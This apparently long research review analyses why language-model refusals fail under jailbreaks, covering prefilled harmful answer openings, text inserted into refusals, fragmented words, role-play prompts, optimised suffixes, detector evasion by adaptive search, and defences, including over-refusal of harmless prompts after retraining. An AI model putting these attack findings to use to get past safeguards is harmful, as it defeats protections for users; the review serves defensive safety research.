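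An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers supplied four tokens of a harmful answer to Llama 3.1 8B and penalised tokens favoured by the base model while the chat model wrote the rest. The attack's success rate fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. The penalty amplifies existing differences between the base and chat models, so the chat model must have kept some preference for safe text after the harmful opening. That preference may be limited to fairly early positions, since the researchers supplied only four tokens, but it shows that training affected more than the first word or two.

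Bach and colleagues then used the same idea in training. Across four models, the success rate of supplied openings fell by 48 to 98 percent. The reduction was smallest in Qwen2.5 7B, where they still succeeded 44.3 percent of the time.

### Autoregressive consistency

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for the weak signal. Autoregressive consistency is a language model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. In the paper's formal definition, for any small number ε there is a position after which the base model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε.

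This matters because a model learns little from a token it already expects. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for the correct token *c* is −log *p<sub>c</sub>*, and its slope with respect to that token's score *z<sub>c</sub>* is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_c}=p_c-1$$

If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the slope is −0.98, so training pushes that word's score up strongly. If it gives a later word 0.95 because the refusal has already begun, the slope is only −0.05. Most of the learning therefore happens at the first few words. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave predictions at later positions close to those of the base model.

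The proof requires more certainty than real models have. It gives an upper bound of 2ε on the squared size of the probabilities' response to changes in the scores. That quantity never exceeds 1/4, so the bound is informative only when the next token has a probability above 87.5 percent. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability rises sharply after the first few tokens and then levels off around 50 percent. Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports only a weaker version of their assumption. However, the averages may include many tokens that the model is almost sure of, and the proof would still apply to those.

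The same tendency can sustain a harmful answer that starts partway through a refusal. The researchers inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B went on to produce harmful text in more than 75 percent of cases, often after many tokens of refusal. Only someone who can write part of the model's answer can do this. Still, it shows that a safe opening doesn't guarantee a safe answer, which is a problem for any explanation based only on the first few tokens.

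The training method of Qi and colleagues gave only partial protection. In a version of Llama 2 trained this way, attacks using a 25-token harmful passage succeeded 3.8 percent of the time when the passage was at the start of the answer and 18.4 percent when it was inserted into a refusal. Training on passages inserted into refusals reversed the pattern, with attacks succeeding 6.5 percent of the time at the start and 2.7 percent in the middle. Both methods were far better than ordinary refusal training, which left the success rate above 75 percent in both positions. But each model recovered best when the passage appeared in the same position as in its training, so safety training can have gaps in the answers it covers as well as in the requests.

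*ShallowDefend* (2026) suggests that concentrating safety training's effect early in the response isn't harmful in itself. In its method, the model assesses the request and records a decision before it answers. Safety training then mainly changes that assessment. The effect is largest near the decision and fades afterwards.

### What a supplied opening does inside the model

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested how an agreeable opening to the model's response overcomes refusal. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a three-word opening reduced the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100 to 3 percent. The effect was similar in three other small models, and the rate fell from 100 to 15 percent in a 14-billion-parameter model. Like a suffix, the opening comes after the request, so it can't change the hidden states there, which already contained a strong sign of harm. For the requests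 that each model went on to answer, a probe's average harm score was between 0.91 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kwon then restored the harm signal at different positions in the answer. Adding it to the first half of a short window, which included the supplied opening, brought back refusal in 42 percent of cases. Adding it throughout the window brought back refusal in 41 percent, and adding it to the second half did so in only 6 percent, even at double strength. The first position of the answer alone gave 9 percent. So refusal fails over an early stretch of several tokens, which broadly matches the divergence measurements. The harm signal isn't the whole explanation, since random directions of the same size restored refusal in about 14 percent of cases in a closely related test.

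Another experiment tested whether the supplied opening disables a safety mechanism or just makes the model likely to continue from it. Preventing the early answer tokens from attending to the opening raised refusals from 3 to 24 percent. In a control that removed the same amount of attention from other text, refusals were 1 percent. In the base version, which had no safety training to disable, blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, while the control left it at 64. An opening therefore seems to work largely through ordinary continuation, as autoregressive consistency predicts. But direct attention can't be the only route, because the safety-trained model still didn't refuse most requests when that attention was blocked.

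To produce a harmful answer, an opening needs to lead towards that answer as well as prevent refusal. When Kwon made the answer begin by offering a poem, the model hardly ever refused, but its answers contained no harmful instructions. With the agreeable opening, 47 percent of answers contained them. These experiments mostly used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and identified refusals by their wording, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

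### Readable prompts that succeed

None of these findings about openings requires rare tokens. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026; a separate group from those who counted glitch tokens and studied fragmentation) ran a broader test of 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters. A language model judged each response nine times, and the majority vote decided the result.

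In one comparison, researchers wrote a readable passage that encouraged the model to comply and placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. It raised the average success rate by only 3 to 5 points at the end of the message, but by 35 to 41 points at the start of the answer. The passage's tokens were equally rare in both cases, but in the first it came before the template tokens that introduce the assistant's answer, and in the second it came after them.

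The scoring probably overstates the danger for models that reason in writing, because it counts a response as unsafe if the reasoning contains harmful text, even when the final answer is a refusal. On one set of requests, responses from four such models were scored unsafe 16.3 percent of the time, but their final answers were unsafe only 10.8 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues also compared individual jailbreak techniques on eight of the models. The most effective groups were role-play, instructions that conflict with refusing, and GCG suffixes. One role-play prompt, written in ordinary language, succeeded on every request in four models released in 2025, including Gemma 3 27B and Ministral 3 14B. The GCG suffixes had been optimised for other models, so they may have been weaker than suffixes made for each model tested. This prevents a fair ranking of role-play against GCG, but it doesn't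 affect the role-play result.

This result shows that refusal can fail without under-trained tokens or scrambled text, and perhaps even without a prompt that developers had overlooked. The same role-play prompt was already popular on a public website when Wei and colleagues tested it in 2023, nearly two years before the first of the four models came out. The developers may still have left it out of their safety data, but competing objectives could also explain why it worked, even if the data included it.

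Some models resist readable prompts much better than odd-looking ones. The table compares the two kinds of prompt on three older models. The first two rows come from Wei and colleagues, and the third comes from Lyu and colleagues, who tested 200 requests.

| Model | Readable prompt | Success | Odd-looking prompt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Role-play | 75% | Base64 request and answer | 34% |
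| Claude v1.3 | Same role-play | 0% | Base64 request and answer | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | PAIR's rewrites | 7.5% | GCG suffix | 34.5% |

Encoded prompts and role-play prompts rank in opposite orders on GPT-4 and Claude, although both models received the same prompts. Differences in safety training are a more likely reason than a general advantage for odd text, which should have made it do better on both models. Claude v1.3 appears to have been trained against harmful role-play, and it refused even a harmless request in that format. But this training evidently did not extend to encoded requests.

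The strongest evidence that odd text has an advantage comes from Llama 2, on which GCG succeeded more than four times as often as PAIR. But GCG searches using the model's weights, while PAIR uses only its answers, so the difference may come from that extra information. AutoDAN, which searches for prompts that remain readable, succeeded on only 0.5 percent of requests. This suggests that requiring readable prompts can make attacks on Llama 2 less effective, as requiring fluency did for the harmless evil twins, although AutoDAN also uses a different search method from GCG.

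Safety training may itself make successful attacks look stranger. Developers can recognise readable jailbreaks more easily and train against them, as Anthropic seems to have done with role-play. Odd prompts will then make up a larger share of those that still work, even if their oddness does nothing to weaken refusal.

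## Defences and what they show about the cause

A defence can test an explanation if it removes one suspected cause and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. Re-encoding glitch tokens came close to this. It kept the characters the same, and unsafe answers fell by about three-quarters. Most defences block the prompt or change several things in it at once, so their success is weaker evidence about why the prompt worked.

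### Filtering out improbable text

If adversarial prompts work because their text is improbable, a filter that rejects improbable text should stop them. Alon and Kamfonas described such a filter in 2023, and so did Jain and colleagues. Both used perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each token of the prompt:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

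Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the text before it, and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the four words of "the cat sat down" probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1. The perplexity is about 18, as if the model were choosing among 18 equally likely words at each step. If the words of "down cat the sat" have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.0001, the perplexity is about 1,800. A filter with a threshold of 500 would accept the first string and reject the second.

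Optimised suffixes tend to have high perplexity. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, note that a search aimed only at defeating refusal produces prompts that are easy to detect by this measure. But a serial number, or a sentence in a language that the scoring model hardly knows, would also have high perplexity. Attackers can also adapt to a filter they know about.

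In *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, Chen (2026) compared seven defences on Vicuna 7B against six kinds of jailbreak. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the theory of escape directions.) The perplexity filter took among the least computation to run but blocked fewer attacks than most of the others. Only one of the six attacks, GCG, produces gibberish, so the filter had little to catch in the other five. This fits the earlier evidence that a jailbreak doesn't need improbable text.

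Even if the filter caught every GCG suffix, that wouldn't show whether improbable text helps an attack succeed. The filter would work equally well whether the odd tokens helped overcome the model's refusal or the search had picked them up by accident.

### Undoing the alteration

Text normalisation turns altered text back into standard text, for example "pengu1n" into "penguin", before it reaches the model. Li and colleagues tested it on five models in their study of fragmentation. It restored refusal in 60 to 100 percent of cases where the attack had replaced letters with digits, and in 75 to 100 percent where it had changed capitals. Where the attack had inserted spaces inside words, normalisation restored no refusals on four of the models and 33 percent on Gemma, though the Gemma figure comes from three cases at most.

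The normaliser never repaired the words split by spaces, so the defence's failure in that case is not evidence against fragmentation as the cause. A digit inside a word is plainly out of place, but a space is a normal character and "pen guin" could be two words, so choosing which spaces to remove takes guesswork.

When normalisation restores the original request, the model receives text it already refused, so the defence's success is limited evidence about why the altered request evaded refusal. Li and colleagues interpret this success as a sign that refusal depends on tokenization and not on meaning. But normalisation changes the characters as well as the tokens, so it can't separate the effect of unusual spelling from that of unusual tokenization. Geh and colleagues' study separates the two better because it used non-canonical tokenizations of unchanged text.

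### Random changes to the prompt

Another group of defences randomly alters the prompt, on the theory that an optimised string stops working when parts of it change. Chen added random noise to the embeddings of 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts with GCG suffixes, then measured how often Vicuna answered without refusing. The rate stayed close to 100 percent for the ordinary prompts but fell quickly for the GCG prompts as the noise increased.

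This result is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliar input defeats refusal. The noisy vectors match no token, so noise makes the input less like the training data, yet it restored refusal. A GCG suffix seems to need a fairly exact combination of vectors, and most equally strange inputs near it don't work. Chen identified refusals by keywords, so any rambling would have counted as an answer, but that error would only make the fall in the attack's success rate look smaller than it was.

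Noise had less effect on readable jailbreaks. Saglam and Kalogerias tested RESTA, a defence that adds noise to several copies of a prompt's embeddings and combines the results by vote. On 2,000 readable jailbreak prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced harmful answers only from 218 to 199. On 400 direct harmful requests, harmful answers rose from 17 to 25. The two studies used different models and amounts of noise, but the contrast suggests that a readable jailbreak works over a wide range of nearby inputs, while an optimised suffix works over a narrow one.

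SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy, and follows the majority. Voting makes the more common outcome even more common. If the responses were independent and the model refused 80 percent of copies, a vote over five copies would result in refusal 94 percent of the time. If the model refused only 40 percent of copies, the vote would result in refusal 32 percent of the time.

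SmoothLLM's random character changes also fragment words. Li and colleagues made ten altered copies of each of 50 harmful requests. The majority vote blocked 88 percent of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 50 percent on Qwen2.5 7B. In Qwen2.5, the average logit gap was +8.9 for the copies the model refused and −0.5 for those it answered, though all the copies came from the same requests. So SmoothLLM can disrupt an optimised suffix, but it can also break the words that would otherwise trigger a refusal.

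How much the defence helps overall depends on the scoring, and neither figure reported for Mistral measures the benefit cleanly. Li and colleagues report harmful answers to 20.2 percent of the 104 requests that the model refused when they were unaltered, and 58.5 percent for all 200 requests. The second figure counts all 96 requests without an initial refusal as harmful successes, so it isn't comparable with the 35 percent that the judge found for the undefended model under attack.

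### A second model as a filter

A separate classifier can screen a prompt before it reaches the chat model. Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that Meta trained to flag unsafe text. It flagged about 95 percent of 40,530 inputs, nearly all of them altered versions of harmful requests. Attack success fell from 37 to 10 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 35 to 7 percent on Mistral 7B. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by less than one percentage point for both models.

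This was the best result of any defence in the comparison. The classifier is about the same size as the models it protected and received the same broken words, yet it usually detected the harm. The altered text must therefore contain enough information for a model of that size to identify a harmful request. A chat model that answers such a request has either failed to extract that information or failed to act on it.

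The classifier's task is easier because it only has to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, but altered prompts can still get past it. With 200 altered versions of each request, a 5 percent miss rate would let through about ten per request if the misses were evenly spread. Most of these evidently failed at the next stage, where the chat model still had to give a harmful answer.

### Retraining on fragmented prompts

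If refusal fails because the safety data contained no fragmented requests, adding some should restore it without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

Li and colleagues tested this on a grid of 68 configurations, with 55 trained checkpoints. The main part of the grid covered two models and varied the training method (supervised fine-tuning or DPO, a form of preference training), the number of examples, whether half the data consisted of ordinary helpful conversations, and whether the harmful prompts were all clean or half fragmented. The rest added other models, training settings and random seeds. The researchers altered the fragmented prompts in the same ways as the attack does and paired them with refusals. For DPO, the rejected answer was the model's own harmful answer to an altered prompt.

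They then attacked each trained model with up to 200 altered versions of 200 HarmBench requests, which they had kept out of the training data. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the results of training with fragmented prompts at the largest size in the main grid. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of harmless prompts refused, both in percent.

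| Model | Before retraining | Preference training | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0 / 7.2 | 35.5 / 7.2 | 6.0 / 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0 / 11.2 | 28.0 / 10.8 | 30.5 / 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0 / 4.4 | 11.0 / 3.6 | 8.5 / 32.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.5 / 8.0 | 11.0 / 8.0 | 7.5 / 13.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.0 / 6.0 | 18.0 / 5.6 | 1.5 / 66.8 |

Preference training left over-refusal almost unchanged but did not reliably protect against attacks. It appeared to work only on Mistral, where the attack success rate fell by 7 percentage points. When the researchers repeated that training four times on a smaller set of 438 pairs, changing only the random seed, the rates were 20, 22, 25 and 37 percent. The average is below the 35 percent measured before training, but one of the four runs showed no improvement. Six further runs on Llama, with more data, gave rates between 35 and 42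 percent, compared with 37 percent before training. Three runs on Qwen2.5 raised the rate from 8 percent to between 9 and 16.5 percent.

Supervised training had larger effects. It made Llama and Gemma much harder to attack, but both then refused two-thirds of the harmless prompts. Li and colleagues count Mistral as a third family in which the training worked, but there attack success fell by only 4.5 points. Three judges scoring the same sample of Llama's answers gave success rates up to 18 points apart, so a 4.5-point drop is weak evidence that the training worked. The judges did agree that supervised training had greatly reduced the success of attacks on Llama.

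The researchers tested whether supervised training had repaired the response to broken words or just made the models more cautious. They ran the space-inserting search on harmful and harmless requests and counted how often it turned a positive logit gap negative. A selective repair should lower this rate only for harmful requests, but both rates fell sharply in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. In Mistral, the rate fell from 94 to 22 percent for harmful requests and from 95.5 to 4 percent for harmless ones. A similar probe that used digits instead of spaces gave the same result for Mistral and Gemma.

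### Was the missing data the cause?

Li and colleagues conclude that filling the gap is not sufficient. They also conclude that it is necessary, which their control with clean prompts makes doubtful. Supervised training on clean harmful prompts reduced the success of the inserted spaces on Llama by 49 points for harmful requests and 55 points for harmless ones. With fragmented prompts in the data, the reductions were 55 and 68 points, not clearly different given the margins of error. Over-refusal was 67.6 percent with clean prompts and 66.8 percent with fragmented ones. Nearly all of the change therefore came from the additional refusal training, whether or not it included fragmented prompts.

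Two configurations showed something like a selective repair. When Qwen3 was trained on fragmented prompts, the spaces became 24 points less effective on harmful requests and no less effective on harmless ones. Qwen2.5 trained only on clean prompts gave almost identical numbers. Both results are marginal, and the second can't come from filling a gap in the training data, because that training included no fragmented prompts.

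The logit gap is also an imperfect guide to behaviour, because a model can become less safe while its gap becomes harder to flip. In a pilot, the researchers trained models on the preferred answers from a public safety dataset, many of which are only less harmful than the alternative. The trained models refused only 8 to 17 percent of harmful requests, but inserted spaces flipped their gap less often than before training.

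Missing data is still a plausible part of the explanation, because the experiment tested it only weakly. The training recipe made Llama refuse far too much with or without fragmented prompts, so it was hard to tell what effect those prompts had. The researchers also fragmented only harmful prompts, so a model could learn to refuse fragmented text in general. Including fragmented harmless requests with helpful answers would have removed that shortcut.

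The size of the trained component may matter as well. The researchers did not update the full models. They used low-rank adapters, which leave each weight matrix *W* fixed and add a small correction:

$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Here *A* and *B* are two narrow trained matrices and *c* is a constant. The inner dimension, or rank, was 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix *W*, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1 percent of the roughly 16.8 million in *W*. An adapter that small can easily make a model refuse more. If refusal fails in the early layers, teaching them to rebuild broken words might take a larger change. Li and colleagues leave training with more capacity to future work.

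### Training against shifted hidden states

Developers can't list every odd input in advance. Latent adversarial training avoids the need for a list by disturbing the hidden states directly during training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into early layers *f* and later layers *g*, and minimise

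$$\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

For each training input *x<sub>i</sub>*, an inner search finds the shift δ<sub>*i*</sub> to the model's hidden state that does the most damage, up to a size limit ε. Training then adjusts the model so that it still produces the right output *y<sub>i</sub>* despite the shift. Ordinary adversarial training works the same way, except that it shifts the input. Shifting the hidden state can cover some states that no known attack produces, and others that no real input could produce.

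This is an attractive test of the coverage-gap explanation. If different odd inputs defeat refusal by moving the hidden state in similar ways, training against those movements should protect a model from strings it has never seen. The results are encouraging for images but modest for text. The gain in a combined measure of accuracy and robustness was 68 percent larger than with ordinary adversarial training for an image classifier tested with 18 unfamiliar attacks. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, tested with misleading passages written by people, the gain was 1.1 percent larger.

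Casper and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B's chat version and report that the method usually improved both robustness and normal performance compared with ordinary adversarial training. But in some set-ups, either kind of training made a language model more responsive to a harmful trigger that the researchers had planted in it. When the training targets refusal, a model can also satisfy the objective just by refusing more, as Llama did in the retraining experiment, so a lower attack rate would mean little without a measure of over-refusal.

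A defence can protect a model against text attacks without protecting it against every possible vector. One of the models that Schwinn and colleagues attacked resisted text attacks but not attacks that used freely chosen vectors. The theorem about safety and usefulness rules out only the perfect removal of escape directions, so it does not rule out this more limited goal.

### Detecting jailbreaks from the hidden states

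Zhang and colleagues look for jailbreaks by tracking a prompt's hidden states through the network's layers. Their detector keeps a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, starting with the closest, and records the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the two closest reference prompts are harmful and the third is harmless, the first recorded rank is 3. The detector averages the ten ranks to get one number per layer, then flags the prompt if its sequence of numbers is unusual for a harmless prompt. It needs no examples of jailbreaks.

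Harmless prompts stay near other harmless prompts throughout the layers. Jailbreaks tend to be close to harmful prompts in the middle layers and move closer to harmless ones later. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the last layer, but here the earlier signs of harm are visible too.

Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the detector gave a randomly chosen GCG prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 93 to 98 percent of the time. The averages over ten attacks, most of them readable, were almost as high, at 92 to 95 percent. If the detector mainly responded to strange text, it should have done much better on GCG than on the other attacks.

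The defence might still be responding to how a request is worded rather than to whether it is harmful. The jailbreaks in the test had added text or unusual wording, while the harmless prompts were ordinary questions and harmless questions with alarming words. *Align in Depth* addressed this problem by disguising harmful and harmless requests in the same way. The ranks also can't show whether a prompt is unfamiliar, because every prompt has a nearest neighbour, however far away it is.

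With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of ordinary prompts, the detector caught 95 percent of GCG prompts on Llama 2 and flagged 2 percent of the harmless questions that contained alarming words. The 2 percent figure may be too low, since a quarter of the harmless reference prompts came from the same benchmark as those questions. On a service where one prompt in 1,000 was a jailbreak, a 5 percent false alarm rate would mean that fewer than 2 percent of the flagged prompts were real attacks.

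Four earlier detectors caught 38 to 83 percent of ordinary GCG prompts, but far fewer when attackers knew the detector and searched for prompts that would both evade it and defeat refusal. Against those prompts, the detectors caught 0 to 28 percent on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues' detector still caught 76 percent on Llama 2 and 85 percent on Vicuna, though a better-designed search might lower those figures.

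The searches could find prompts that scored as harmless on each earlier detector but still got harmful answers. On Vicuna, this worked in 81 to 92 percent of cases. So the unusual activity these detectors picked up in ordinary GCG prompts was mostly a by-product of the search, and the attack could work without it.

### Correcting the vectors, or thinking first

Saglam and Kalogerias' method of adjusting embeddings works on a single prompt while the model is running. It needs no gradient from the model. Instead, it tries small random changes to the prompt's embeddings, lets the model answer each version, and sends the answers to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores them for harm. From these scores it estimates a direction:

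$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Here *X* is the prompt's embeddings, *U<sub>i</sub>* is a random direction, μ is the size of the change, and Φ is the harm score of the resulting answer. The method then moves the embeddings in the direction opposite to *g*. If a random change lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4, the method moves the embeddings in the same direction as that change. If the change raises the score to 0.8, it moves them in the opposite direction.

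On 2,000 readable jailbreak prompts, the number of answers flagged as harmful fell from 218 to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and from 165 to zero for Qwen3 14B, usually within one or two steps. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the five models, it fell from 278 to 59. The same moderation service guided the changes and judged the results, so the method may partly have exploited the service's blind spots. The scores also measure how harmful the text is, so a low score does not mean the model refused.

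In earlier experiments, Saglam and Kalogerias tried running the method in reverse to make answers more harmful, but it failed. Small random changes around a refused prompt nearly always led to another refusal, so the method had no signal to follow. Like Chen's noise experiment, this suggests that leaving the set of real embeddings is not enough to defeat refusal. Schwinn and colleagues' attack succeeded because it followed the model's gradient towards a particular goal. Saglam and Kalogerias corrected only readable prompts, so their study doesn't show whether the same small changes would neutralise a garbled string.

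Reasoning before answering made Qwen3 4B's answers to altered requests safer, apparently by restoring the missing tokens. Li and colleagues examined 154 of the model's reasoning texts and found that 99 percent of the refusals followed an explicit discussion of safety. This favours explanations in which the model can recover the meaning of a broken word, but not in time for the first token of its answer.

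### Frontier models

These defence tests used open models with at most 20 billion parameters, largely because most of the methods need access to weights, embeddings or hidden states. Frontier models differ in size and training, and the services that run them may also screen text with separate classifiers. If such a service refuses a garbled prompt, an outsider often can't tell whether the model detected the harm or a classifier blocked the text.

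Testers would need separate jailbreak success rates for glitch tokens, fragmented words, optimised suffixes and readable prompts, rather than a single rate, to show whether unusual tokens are a particular weakness of such a service. They would need to test each type on the same requests, with the outer filters switched on and off. The user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 suggest that the newest vocabularies still contain entries that their models handle badly, but the reports don't measure refusal. Claude Sonnet 4's weakness to harmful text at the start of its answer isn't evidence about garbled input either, because it involved readable text.
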